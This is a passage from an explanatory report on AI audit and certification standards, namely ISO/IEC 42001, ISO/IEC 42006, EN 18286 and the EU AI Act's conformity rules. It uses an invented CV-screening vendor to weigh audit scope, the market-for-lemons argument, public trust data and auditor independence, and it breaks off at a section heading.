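# Auditing standards for AI in industry: what they can and cannot do for trust and adoption

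## What an AI audit standard is and why it is expected to increase adoption

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. An AI audit standard is a published document that sets out those criteria, or the methods for checking them, so that different auditors examining the same system look for the same things and report them in the same terms. Depending on the standard, an audit may also cover the system's training data and how customers use the system.

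Many governments, companies and researchers expect AI audit standards to increase the use of AI as well as make it safer. They reason that firms and the public hold back partly because outsiders cannot tell whether a system is sound, and that a common, independent check would let them. This argument has a respected basis in economics, but it depends on several claims that each need their own evidence.

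### Kettles and company accounts

The vocabulary of auditing is older than AI, and an electric kettle illustrates most of it. A standard is a published set of agreed requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Engineers and manufacturers have agreed on standards for how safe household appliances must be, including what may happen when a kettle boils dry. A laboratory tests a sample kettle against the standard. If it passes, an independent body provides certification, a written statement that the product meets the standard, and the manufacturer prints that body's mark on the base.

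The shopper has probably never heard of the certifier and cannot tell a careful one from a careless one. Accreditation addresses this problem by having an authorised body formally recognise that a certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes UKAS's task as confirming that organisations can certify, test and inspect competently, impartially and consistently.

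Company accounting is a good guide to what "audit" means. An auditor examines a firm's books against accounting rules and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. Investors who never see the books rely on that opinion. Auditing is one form of assurance, the wider activity of producing evidence that helps others judge whether they can rely on something. A software company that publishes its own test results is also providing assurance, even without an independent examination. An audit can produce a list of faults instead of a certificate.

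An AI system is harder to certify than a kettle because it may change with the next update and behave differently for each customer. Some standards, called management-system standards, therefore cover how an organisation runs its processes. A system-level audit examines one AI system in a stated use and measures what it does. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" may not know whether the organisation's processes or the AI system itself was assessed.

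*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains. The paper proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The UK government says that technical standards for AI, and for those who check it, are still developing, so it is unclear exactly what requirements either should meet.

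### An invented case, and two kinds of black box

Suppose a vendor sells a CV-screening model to 40 employers. The model scores each job application from 0 to 100 for how well the applicant fits the job. The vendor trained it on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Each employer sets its own cut-off, and its recruiters read only the applications that score above it. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops or supplies the system. The employers are deployers, organisations that use the system in their own work. The applicants, who are neither providers nor deployers, did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

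An employer that asks why an applicant scored 41 may hear that the model is a black box. The term "black box" has two meanings that call for different remedies.

The vendor may be withholding information, such as its training data, its code or the results of its own tests. Disclosure could end this kind of opacity. The UK government lists several reasons why firms are reluctant to share such material even with an assurance provider they are working with. They worry about commercial confidentiality, put delivery first, or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some also fear giving away too much because nobody has told them what an auditor needs. A law or a contract clause can require firms to disclose this material.

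Even if the vendor hands over everything, the employer's question may still have no good answer. A model of this type can have millions or billions of numerical settings, which the training process adjusted step by step until the scores fitted the examples. Nobody wrote a rule that gives this applicant a 41, and nobody can read such a rule from the numbers. A model is called uninterpretable when even people with full access to it cannot fully explain its outputs from its internals.

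Either condition can exist without the other. A vendor could score CVs with twelve plain rules and keep the rules as a trade secret, in which case the system would be easy to understand but hidden. Many large AI models remain hard to explain even though anyone can download their full settings. A disclosure rule would solve the first problem but not the second, because the model's owner has no explanation to disclose. Disclosure does help an auditor test an uninterpretable model, since it shows who appears in the training data and allows the auditor to run thousands of trial CVs through the system. Those tests provide evidence of what the model does but do not explain why it does it.

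Even when a vendor withholds information, publishing all of it is not always the right solution. The hypothetical vendor could not publish its training data without exposing the people who wrote the applications in it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that many important details are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They propose the arrangement that financial auditors use, in which an independent examiner sees the private material and publishes only a conclusion.

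In their account, such an arrangement aims for well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is, rather than simply more trust. If the CV-screening model is poor, a good audit should make employers trust it less, and some of them should stop using it. The argument that audits increase adoption therefore depends on a seldom-stated assumption that a fair number of the systems now under suspicion deserve more trust than they get.

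### The argument from audit to adoption

Audit standards are expected to increase adoption by helping buyers judge vendors' claims. An employer comparing CV-screening tools sees demonstrations and sales documents that look much alike, so it doubts every vendor's promises, including the honest ones. If all the vendors underwent the same audit, the employer would have evidence it could compare. A certificate from a credible body would let a purchasing manager use that evidence without reading a test report. The employer would then trust the tools that passed, and so buy more of them.

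George Akerlof gave the classic account of the opening step in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains how hidden differences in quality can destroy a market. A lemon is American slang for a bad used car. The seller knows whether the car is a lemon but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep their cars. This makes the average car on sale worse, so buyers lower their offers again.

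Some invented figures show how this would work for CV-screening tools. Half the tools on the market are good and half are bad. A good tool is worth £100,000 a year to an employer and costs its vendor £70,000 to supply. A bad one is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. An employer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × £100,000 + 0.5 × £20,000 = £60,000

That is below the £70,000 that a good tool costs to supply, so the vendors of good tools leave. Employers realise that only bad tools remain, so they will now pay no more than £20,000. No good tools are sold, even though each would have created £30,000 more in value than it cost, and this happens without anyone lying or behaving foolishly.

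The market would not collapse if more than 62.5% of the tools were good. The average value would then exceed £70,000 and the good vendors would stay, though the bad ones would collect the same price. Under the lemons argument, certification would therefore bring a large gain only where bad products are common enough to pull the price below the cost of good ones. Otherwise, it would mainly shift money from bad vendors to good ones.

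Certification can bring good tools back to the market. If an audit costs £5,000, passes every good tool and fails every bad one, employers can safely pay up to £100,000 for a certified tool, and vendors of good tools can sell at a profit again. Real audits make mistakes, and the market can tolerate only a limited number. If all vendors apply and the audit passes 95% of the good tools and 30% of the bad ones, about 76% of certified tools are good. A certified tool is then worth about £81,000 on average, and trade continues. If the audit instead passes 60% of the bad tools, only about 61% of certified tools are good, and their average value falls to about £69,000. Vendors of good tools cannot cover their costs at that price, let alone the audit fee, so the market fails again despite certification.

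Akerlof also pointed out that markets have other defences, such as guarantees and brand names. The hypothetical vendor could offer a refund, or an employer could try the model on last year's applications and compare the scores with its recruiters' decisions. So the lemons argument establishes a need for some believable signal of quality, but not necessarily an audit standard. The case for an audit standard is stronger here than it would be for cars. The buyer of a bad car finds out within months, but an employer may use a bad screening tool for years without noticing, because it never meets the good applicants the model turned away. A vendor could therefore offer refunds it would rarely have to pay, and keep a good reputation while selling a bad tool. But an employer that cannot observe the tool's faults also cannot easily detect a worthless certificate.

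Governments use this argument to justify policy. The UK government maintains that assurance can raise confidence in AI, and so support adoption and economic growth, by giving people ways to measure and communicate how trustworthy a system is. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024, restates that Act's aims in its first recital, a numbered paragraph that gives reasons for the law. One aim is "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that broad and lasting adoption needs trust built on credible scrutiny by independent experts.

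These are statements of what ought to happen, and the people who make them have an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that assess AI systems, and the UK government wants its domestic assurance industry, which it valued at about £1 billion in 2024, to grow. In Europe, a regime meant to encourage the uptake of AI made things harder, at least for a while, for the firms that supply it. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the law takes it to meet the requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. But the standards came late, and the second recital of the Digital Omnibus lists that delay among the causes of a compliance burden "heavier than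 expected".

### Where the chain can break

Each step of the argument can fail while the others hold. The employers in the invented case might already know enough from their own trials to judge the screening model, so they would learn nothing new from an audit. Or the audits might not be comparable, because two auditors who follow the same loosely worded standard can test the model on different sets of applicants. The UK government acknowledges a related danger when it considers certifying auditors' methods: best practice is still emerging, so a certificate may suggest a consensus that does not exist.

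A rigorous audit can also fail to persuade anyone if it comes from an unknown firm. According to the UK government, the public cares as much about which organisation checks an AI product as about the process it follows. A careless audit from a famous firm is worse, because it raises trust in a system without good grounds. It would still count as a success if judged by adoption alone, which is a crude measure.

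A certificate may also fail to create trust, and researchers have begun to test this step in experiments with labels. An employer might believe everything in the certificate and still feel uneasy because it was worried about lawsuits or how its staff would react. Finally, trust may not lead to a purchase. A company that receives thirty applications a year has no use for a screening model, however good, but with thirty thousand applications it may buy one it does not much trust.

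### Distrust and use in 2026

At least in the United States, there is plenty of distrust of AI for a certificate to address. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

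*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys about AI, all based on random samples, because answers depend on how the question is worded. The size of the gap varies a good deal with the wording, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey that offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. Opinion has also become more negative. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now, although Pew changed the phrasing of its question slightly in between.

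Attitudes towards AI vary by region, so the American figures do not represent the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness overall, often in the same people. Respondents in Asia and Latin America leaned towards excitement, and those in Europe and North America towards nervousness. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports a similar divide in trust, with 39% of people in advanced economies trusting AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones.

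An audit may not be able to relieve this kind of distrust. The lemons argument concerns buyers who cannot judge a product. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about jobs or human survival, and a certificate for a CV-screening model has no bearing on either. In another poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Questions about companies are more relevant, and the answers also show distrust. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that most Americans have little or no trust in the way businesses use AI, and that trust in businesses to use it responsibly has declined.

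Meanwhile, AI use is growing. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four American adults uses chatbots daily, and that more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of people who used AI daily in their jobs rose from 15% to 23%, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Low trust has evidently not stopped adoption. It may have slowed it, but national trends cannot show by how much.

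Comparisons between individuals seem to support the adoption argument more. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft in which frequent users of AI tended to trust it more. But Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), told Gault that the survey cannot show whether trust leads people to use AI or use leads them to trust it. If it is mostly use that leads to trust, a free trial might increase adoption more than a certificate would. The survey also measured only whether people trust AI to give accurate information, and Diego-Rosell noted that trust can equally concern safety, fairness or privacy.

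People also do not always choose to use an AI system. In the invented case, a recruiter may use the screening model every day because the employer bought it, and an applicant who distrusts it completely must still submit a CV through it to be considered for the job.

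## Choosing the standard and the scope of the audit

Whoever commissions an audit must first decide what the auditor will examine and which published criteria apply. These decisions limit what the audit can find. An audit of a company's procedures, however careful, cannot produce findings about a model's errors. In the invented case, the vendor of the CV-screening model could truthfully call itself "certified" even if nobody scored any CVs during the audit.

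### The organisation, the model or the system in use

An auditor who examines the organisation reads its policies, interviews its staff and samples its records, and can then make a claim such as "the vendor has a procedure for testing new versions, and followed it for the six versions we checked". An auditor who examines the model runs it on a fixed set of CVs and can report how well one version ranks them. An auditor who examines the system in use also looks at the software around the model, the cut-offs that employers set and what recruiters do with the scores. Without examining these, an auditor cannot make claims about what happened to real applicants.

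A good result for a model may not carry over to its use. Suppose a model scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply to an employer with a cut-off of 50. If 600 men and 540 women pass, the women's pass rate is 90% of the men's. A second employer receives the same applications, with the same scores, but sets its cut-off at 70. If 200 men and 120 women pass there, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. An auditor who tested the model alone would notice this difference only by trying the cut-offs that employers actually use.

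Jakob Mökander argues that work on auditing processes and work on auditing technology have developed with little contact, and that an effective audit has to link them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. A certificate that covers only the organisation depends on the assumption that good procedures lead to good systems. Kim and colleagues regard this assumption as widely accepted, but add that proving it would take long studies across several fields.

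Auditing the organisation has one clear advantage. A test of a model's March version reveals little about the version that replaces it in April, but a procedure that requires the vendor to retest every version covers both. Ideally, a buyer would want both evidence of the procedure and a recent test result.

Standards for organisations are also further along than standards for AI systems. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists the international standard for AI management systems as published. It lists a guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems (ISO/IEC 42007) and a series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119) as still under development in July 2026. A vendor that wants a recognised certificate will therefore usually find it easier to certify its organisation than its product.

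### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) describes how certification works from the perspective of an auditor at Schellman, a firm that sells certification. Sigman says that Microsoft requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

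The company begins by writing a scope statement listing the sites, activities and AI systems that its management system covers. It has to consider its own circumstances and the people its work affects, but it chooses the scope itself. The invented vendor could include model development and leave out customer support. The auditor would then have no reason to look at how the vendor handles complaints from employers.

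Within that boundary, the company carries out a risk assessment by identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each problem would be, and comparing the results with criteria it has set for itself. A separate impact assessment considers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. For example, the vendor's risk assessment might record that a biased model would lead to lawsuits and lost customers, while its impact assessment should record that qualified people would miss interviews without learning why.

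The company then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce the risks it has found. One example is a rule that someone other than the developer must test each new version before it goes live. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the company compares its choices with this list to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. The list includes controls on company policy, impact assessment, data management and the stages of an AI system's life.

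The standard lets a company leave out a control if it can justify doing so, although Sigman writes of compliance with all 38. The company's statement of applicability records which controls it has adopted, which it has excluded and why. This is often more informative than the certificate, which usually identifies the statement only by version number or date. Suppose the vendor excludes a control on outside suppliers because it buys no data. The buyer would have reason to doubt that exclusion if it learned that a contractor labels the vendor's training CVs, since the contractor is also an outside supplier.

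After the company has audited itself and corrected the problems it found, the certifier audits it in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. This typically takes one or two days. In stage 2, which takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents require. At the vendor, the auditor might pick several past releases, ask for their test records and interview the people who approved the releases. The company must deal with any failures to meet the standard, known as nonconformities, before it receives the certificate.

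The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns for a shorter surveillance visit in the second and third years to check a sample of the controls and how the management system is working. To stay certified beyond three years, the company needs another full audit. A software vendor may release dozens of versions during those three years, so the certificate's value between visits depends on whether staff keep following the procedures.

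Nothing stops an unaccredited firm from issuing its own certificates. Sigman recalls an organisation that announced it was the first to be certified before the final standard had come out. An accredited certifier has to undergo yearly checks, and the accreditation body watches it carry out an audit. These certifiers have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025.

### What the certificate does not establish

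An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no finding about the accuracy or fairness of any AI system. The standard requires a company to decide how it will test its systems and by what criteria, but does not set minimum scores. For example, one vendor of a screening tool might release a version only if it picks the better-qualified of two applicants in 90% of test pairs, while another accepts 60%, when chance would give 50%. If both write down their threshold, run the test and keep the results, both could pass the same audit.

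The standard also does not specify which groups a fairness test must compare or how large a gap between them is acceptable. A vendor might compare the scores of men and women but never those of older and younger applicants, because it did not list age as a concern in its risk assessment. A competent auditor would probably challenge that omission, but the outcome would depend on the auditor's judgement and the vendor's arguments.

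The standard would be hard to write differently, because hospitals, banks and software firms all use it and no single error rate would suit them all. The certificate still gives an employer evidence that the vendor looks for problems in an organised way, which is useful if the alternative is a vendor that does no testing. Some newer schemes, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, test the product as well as checking the organisation.

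Certification also does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act or any other regulation, as Sigman warns. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers about AI standards, explains that ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

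### EN 18286 and its unfinished companions

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, publish the new standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". Their joint AI committee includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. The two organisations adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

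CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. This requires, among other things, a legal compliance strategy, procedures for design and testing, a data management system, and staff accountable for each part. ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company considerable freedom to set its own objectives, whereas the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers.

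A provider that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. The presumption does not cover everything the quality system manages. For example, Article 17 requires a provider to have a risk management system, but Article 9 sets out what that system must achieve, and a separate standard will cover the Article 9 requirements.

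That standard and several others are unfinished. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the five companion standards below were all still drafts in July 2026. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Main AI Act article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Danish consultation until 30 July 2026 |
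| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Danish consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Danish consultation until 30 July 2026 |

Consultation dates differ between countries. In Germany, consultation on the risk management draft runs from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. According to DIN's project page, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels, so providers will still have to decide how much risk is acceptable once the standard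 is complete.

To finish these standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC announced a temporary measure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). It lets a draft skip the usual formal vote if the consultation goes well, and the two organisations will deal with any comments from the consultation in the next version. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards. If a companion standard takes the shorter route, its first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, so an auditor would benefit from reading their comments.

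The delay also led the European Union to postpone the law's obligations for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Standalone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The law firm Arthur Cox gives their original deadline as 2 August 2026 and includes employment among the areas, so the change applies to CV screening. High-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

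EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard comes out on 30 March 2027 and moves at the same pace, providers of standalone systems will have only roughly five months to apply it before the deadline. They can comply with the Act without the standard, but they would have to show how they meet each requirement. An auditor who uses a draft as criteria should give its date in the report, because the text may change.

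### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the areas in Annex III, including employment, Article 43 lets providers do this assessment themselves, without an independent body. The 2026 amendment replaced only the part of Article 43 that deals with regulated products, so this rule still applies.

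The invented vendor is British, but some of its 40 customers recruit in the EU. The Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The vendor also could not avoid high-risk status by arguing that its model does only a minor task, because that exemption excludes systems that profile people, and scoring job applicants is profiling.

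To assess itself, the vendor would check its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It would also confirm that its design process and its plans for monitoring the model match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU product law. An employer that sees the mark might wrongly assume that someone independent had examined the model.

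The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission writes where standards are lacking. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, must assess the system's conformity.

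For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, such as the law on machinery or medical devices. The European Union's amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards. They may now do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which include risk, data, logging and cybersecurity. EN 18286 cannot satisfy this condition because it covers Article 17, which is in Section 3. The delay to the companion standards therefore affects who carries out the assessment as well as how.

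The Act's drafters justified limiting outside assessment, at least at first, by citing how much experience professional certifiers had and the different risks involved. Their reasoning has some merit, since a shortage of competent assessors could delay good products while adding little scrutiny. But self-assessment does little to solve the lemons problem, so employers that want independent evidence about a CV-screening model will have to ask for it in the contract.

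### The Carnegie Mellon framework

For an employer that does ask, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University offer one of the more complete published methods for examining a single AI system. They call it assurance and reserve "audit" for checks on a system's results, usually after launch. Their method is also an audit in the ordinary sense, because it ends in a report that grades the system against stated criteria.

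The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix shows how far each role is involved at each stage, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it after launch. The assessor uses this matrix and a set of prepared questions to interview people in each role, and collects data, code, models and documents.

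The assessor then grades the system with a maturity matrix, which has four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The matrix divides each stage into topics, and the assessor grades the process and the outcome of each topic separately. One topic is how well the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how people do the task today gets the lowest grade for process. If the old way of working is better in every relevant respect, the outcome gets the lowest grade, even if the team planned carefully. All topics carry equal weight so that the matrix suits any use, although an auditor of a hiring tool might reasonably want bias to count for more than workflow.

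The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. Three describe how well it complies with baseline expectations and best practice, and the fourth means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The fourth rating is useful because a vendor that withholds its data receives a visible result instead of a report that doesn't mention the missing data. The assessor also recommends improvements based on what the matrix requires for the next level up.

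Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. To assess a private company's tool for tagging business documents, they interviewed four employees. They found that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". By the time of the assessment, the company had already abandoned the tool without deploying it.

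The other system, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end users. One of these users wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover made both assessments harder because some people who had made early decisions had left. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable.

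These trials are a weak basis for a standard. The team collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so it did not test the half of the method that grades outcomes against such evidence. It interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected, and an end user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The team had also used its interviews about the document tool to help design the maturity matrix, which unsurprisingly fitted that tool.

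The team found six outside experts through its own network and referrals. They mostly thought the framework sound and easy to learn, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements, and one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues accept that organisations currently lack the incentives to do so, and call their own evidence exploratory. Part of their funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, a large accounting firm.

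The framework is therefore most useful for now as a source of questions and a structure for a report. An employer that adopts it for the CV-screening model would still have to specify the accuracy and fairness tests and make sure that the assessor gets the data to run them.

### Two scope statements for one product

The scope statement is where a buyer can see which of these choices the vendor has made. Suppose the invented vendor obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with this scope:

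> The AI management system for the design and development of recruitment software at the Leeds office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 2.

Even if the certificate is accurate, an employer that sees it next to the CV-screening model on the vendor's website could draw several wrong conclusions. It might assume that the auditor tested the model, although the certificate concerns a management system. It might expect the vendor to notice if the model's scores became less reliable over time, but the certificate's scope, "design and development", leaves out monitoring after the sale. It might also assume that the audit covered the team that prepares the training data, but if that team is in another city, the auditor may never have visited it.

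A buyer can find most of these gaps in a few minutes. The company name on the certificate should match the one in the sales contract, because a certificate for a parent company may not cover the subsidiary that makes the product. The certificate should cover the sites and activities the buyer depends on, especially running and updating the system. The buyer should also check the dates and the certifier's accreditation, and ask for the statement of applicability. A vendor may refuse to share the full statement for security reasons, but it should at least explain which controls it excluded.

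An adequate scope for the same product has to describe an audit of the system as well as the organisation:

> The audit covers version 4.2 of the CV-screening model, as supplied to 40 employers in Britain and the EU for shortlisting applicants for office jobs. It includes the vendor's procedures at all sites and at the contractor that labels its training data, as well as the sources and content of that data. It also includes the model's accuracy, and its pass rates by sex, age group and ethnicity, at every cut-off that employers used between January and June 2026, and recruiters' use of the scores at six employers that the auditor selected. It excludes applications in languages other than English and decisions made after shortlisting. Findings on accuracy and pass rates apply to version 4.2 only.

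An employer can use this statement to tell whether the audit applies to it. The audit does not apply to an employer that recruits warehouse staff, or to one that has just received version 4.3, which can ask the vendor what changed. The 34 employers that the auditor did not visit learn how the model scored applicants at their cut-offs, but not whether their own recruiters use the scores sensibly.

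The broader audit is also harder to arrange. The recruiters work for the vendor's customers, so the vendor cannot promise access to them unless its sales contracts provide for it. Data on ethnicity is also difficult to use because EU law gives it special protection. The EU's amendment lets providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, but forbids them to pass it to other parties under that permission. An outside auditor may therefore have to design the test, watch the vendor run it and see only the totals.

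## Choosing the auditor and securing independence

An employer needs an auditor with enough skill to find faults and enough independence to report them. Accreditation and new American audit laws address both, but they mostly let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An experiment with factory inspections in India suggests that this arrangement can make audits unreliable even when the auditors are qualified.

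### Internal, customer-led and third-party audits

The vendor of the hypothetical CV-screening model could ask its own staff to audit it. Internal auditors are cheap, have full access, and can report faults to the engineers before a new version goes out. But employers who use the model have less reason to believe these auditors, because the vendor pays them.

In a customer-led audit, an employer examines the vendor or hires someone to do so. The employer can use its own past applications and cut-off, which reveals more about its risks than a general audit would. But the vendor has to cooperate, and a bank with 5,000 vacancies a year may get to see the model's test records when a small charity would get only marketing material. The employer's interests also differ from the applicants'. If the model rejects good older applicants but enough good younger ones remain, the employer loses little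 and may not check carefully for the problem.

A third-party audit comes from a body that neither made the system nor uses it. Many people can rely on its findings, including regulators and rejected applicants, and sharing the audit saves money. If each of the 40 employers commissioned a customer-led audit for £15,000, they would spend £600,000 in total and the vendor would answer the same questions 40 times. A more thorough shared audit for £60,000 would cost them £1,500 each.

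The term "third-party" has two meanings. International standards bodies call an independent certifier a third party even if the vendor hires and pays it. In *Going pro?*, a discussion paper on the AI assurance industry, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use the term only for reviewers who have no contract with the audited company, and call a hired auditor a second party. By their definition, an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a second-party audit. They add that the line is often blurred in practice and that people call both kinds "independent". A buyer will learn more from asking who hired and pays the auditor than from the label.

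### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of a certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules in ISO (2025), a certifier may not advise a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may it carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if the content is generic, and it may visit the client before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready.

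During the audit, the certifier can point out a weakness but cannot recommend a specific solution. Suppose an auditor notices that the vendor does not retest the model when a supplier changes the software that extracts text from CVs. The auditor can record this, but if they designed the missing test, they would be judging their own work at the next visit.

Other rules concern competence and resources. The certifier has to define what each person involved in a certification must know, including technical knowledge of AI. A binding annex covers how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter ones. The certifier also needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage from breaches of ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. ISO notes that it is not product liability, so it probably would not compensate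 an applicant whom an AI system rejected because of a faulty score.

An accreditation body such as UKAS can enforce ISO/IEC 42006 by using it as the criteria for examining a certifier. Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a firm accredited to certify information security may not be accredited for AI. A buyer can check what a firm is accredited for in the accreditation body's public register.

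Even so, an accreditation body sees only a sample of a certifier's work. It also assesses how well the certifier audits management systems, which is a different skill from measuring whether a model treats older applicants fairly. The client still chooses the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 adopts the principles in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which list the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. The ban on consulting removes one source of pressure, but an auditor may still want to keep the client.

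### When the audited company chooses and pays

Some invented figures show how strong that pressure can be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of £15,000 a year from the vendor and can expect to keep a satisfied client for five years. The client is then worth £75,000, which the auditor would probably lose by failing the model. If the auditor passes a bad model and someone finds out, legal claims and lost business will cost it £500,000. Considering money alone, a false pass pays if the chance of exposure, *p*, is low enough that:

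*p* × £500,000 < £75,000

This is true of any chance below 15%. Few auditors would work this out, and the pressure usually has subtler effects. An auditor may accept a narrower scope, or believe an explanation that needed another day's checking.

Fear of losing its reputation does not always stop an auditor from passing a client that should fail. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audit laws, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved the books of the energy company Enron. Andersen did so despite having an enormous reputation to lose. Reputation is likely to work even less well for CV screening, where an employer may never discover a false pass.

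Illinois and California both forbid paying an auditor based on the audit's result. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves the £75,000 in place, because the vendor can still pay this year's fee in full and hire a different auditor next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

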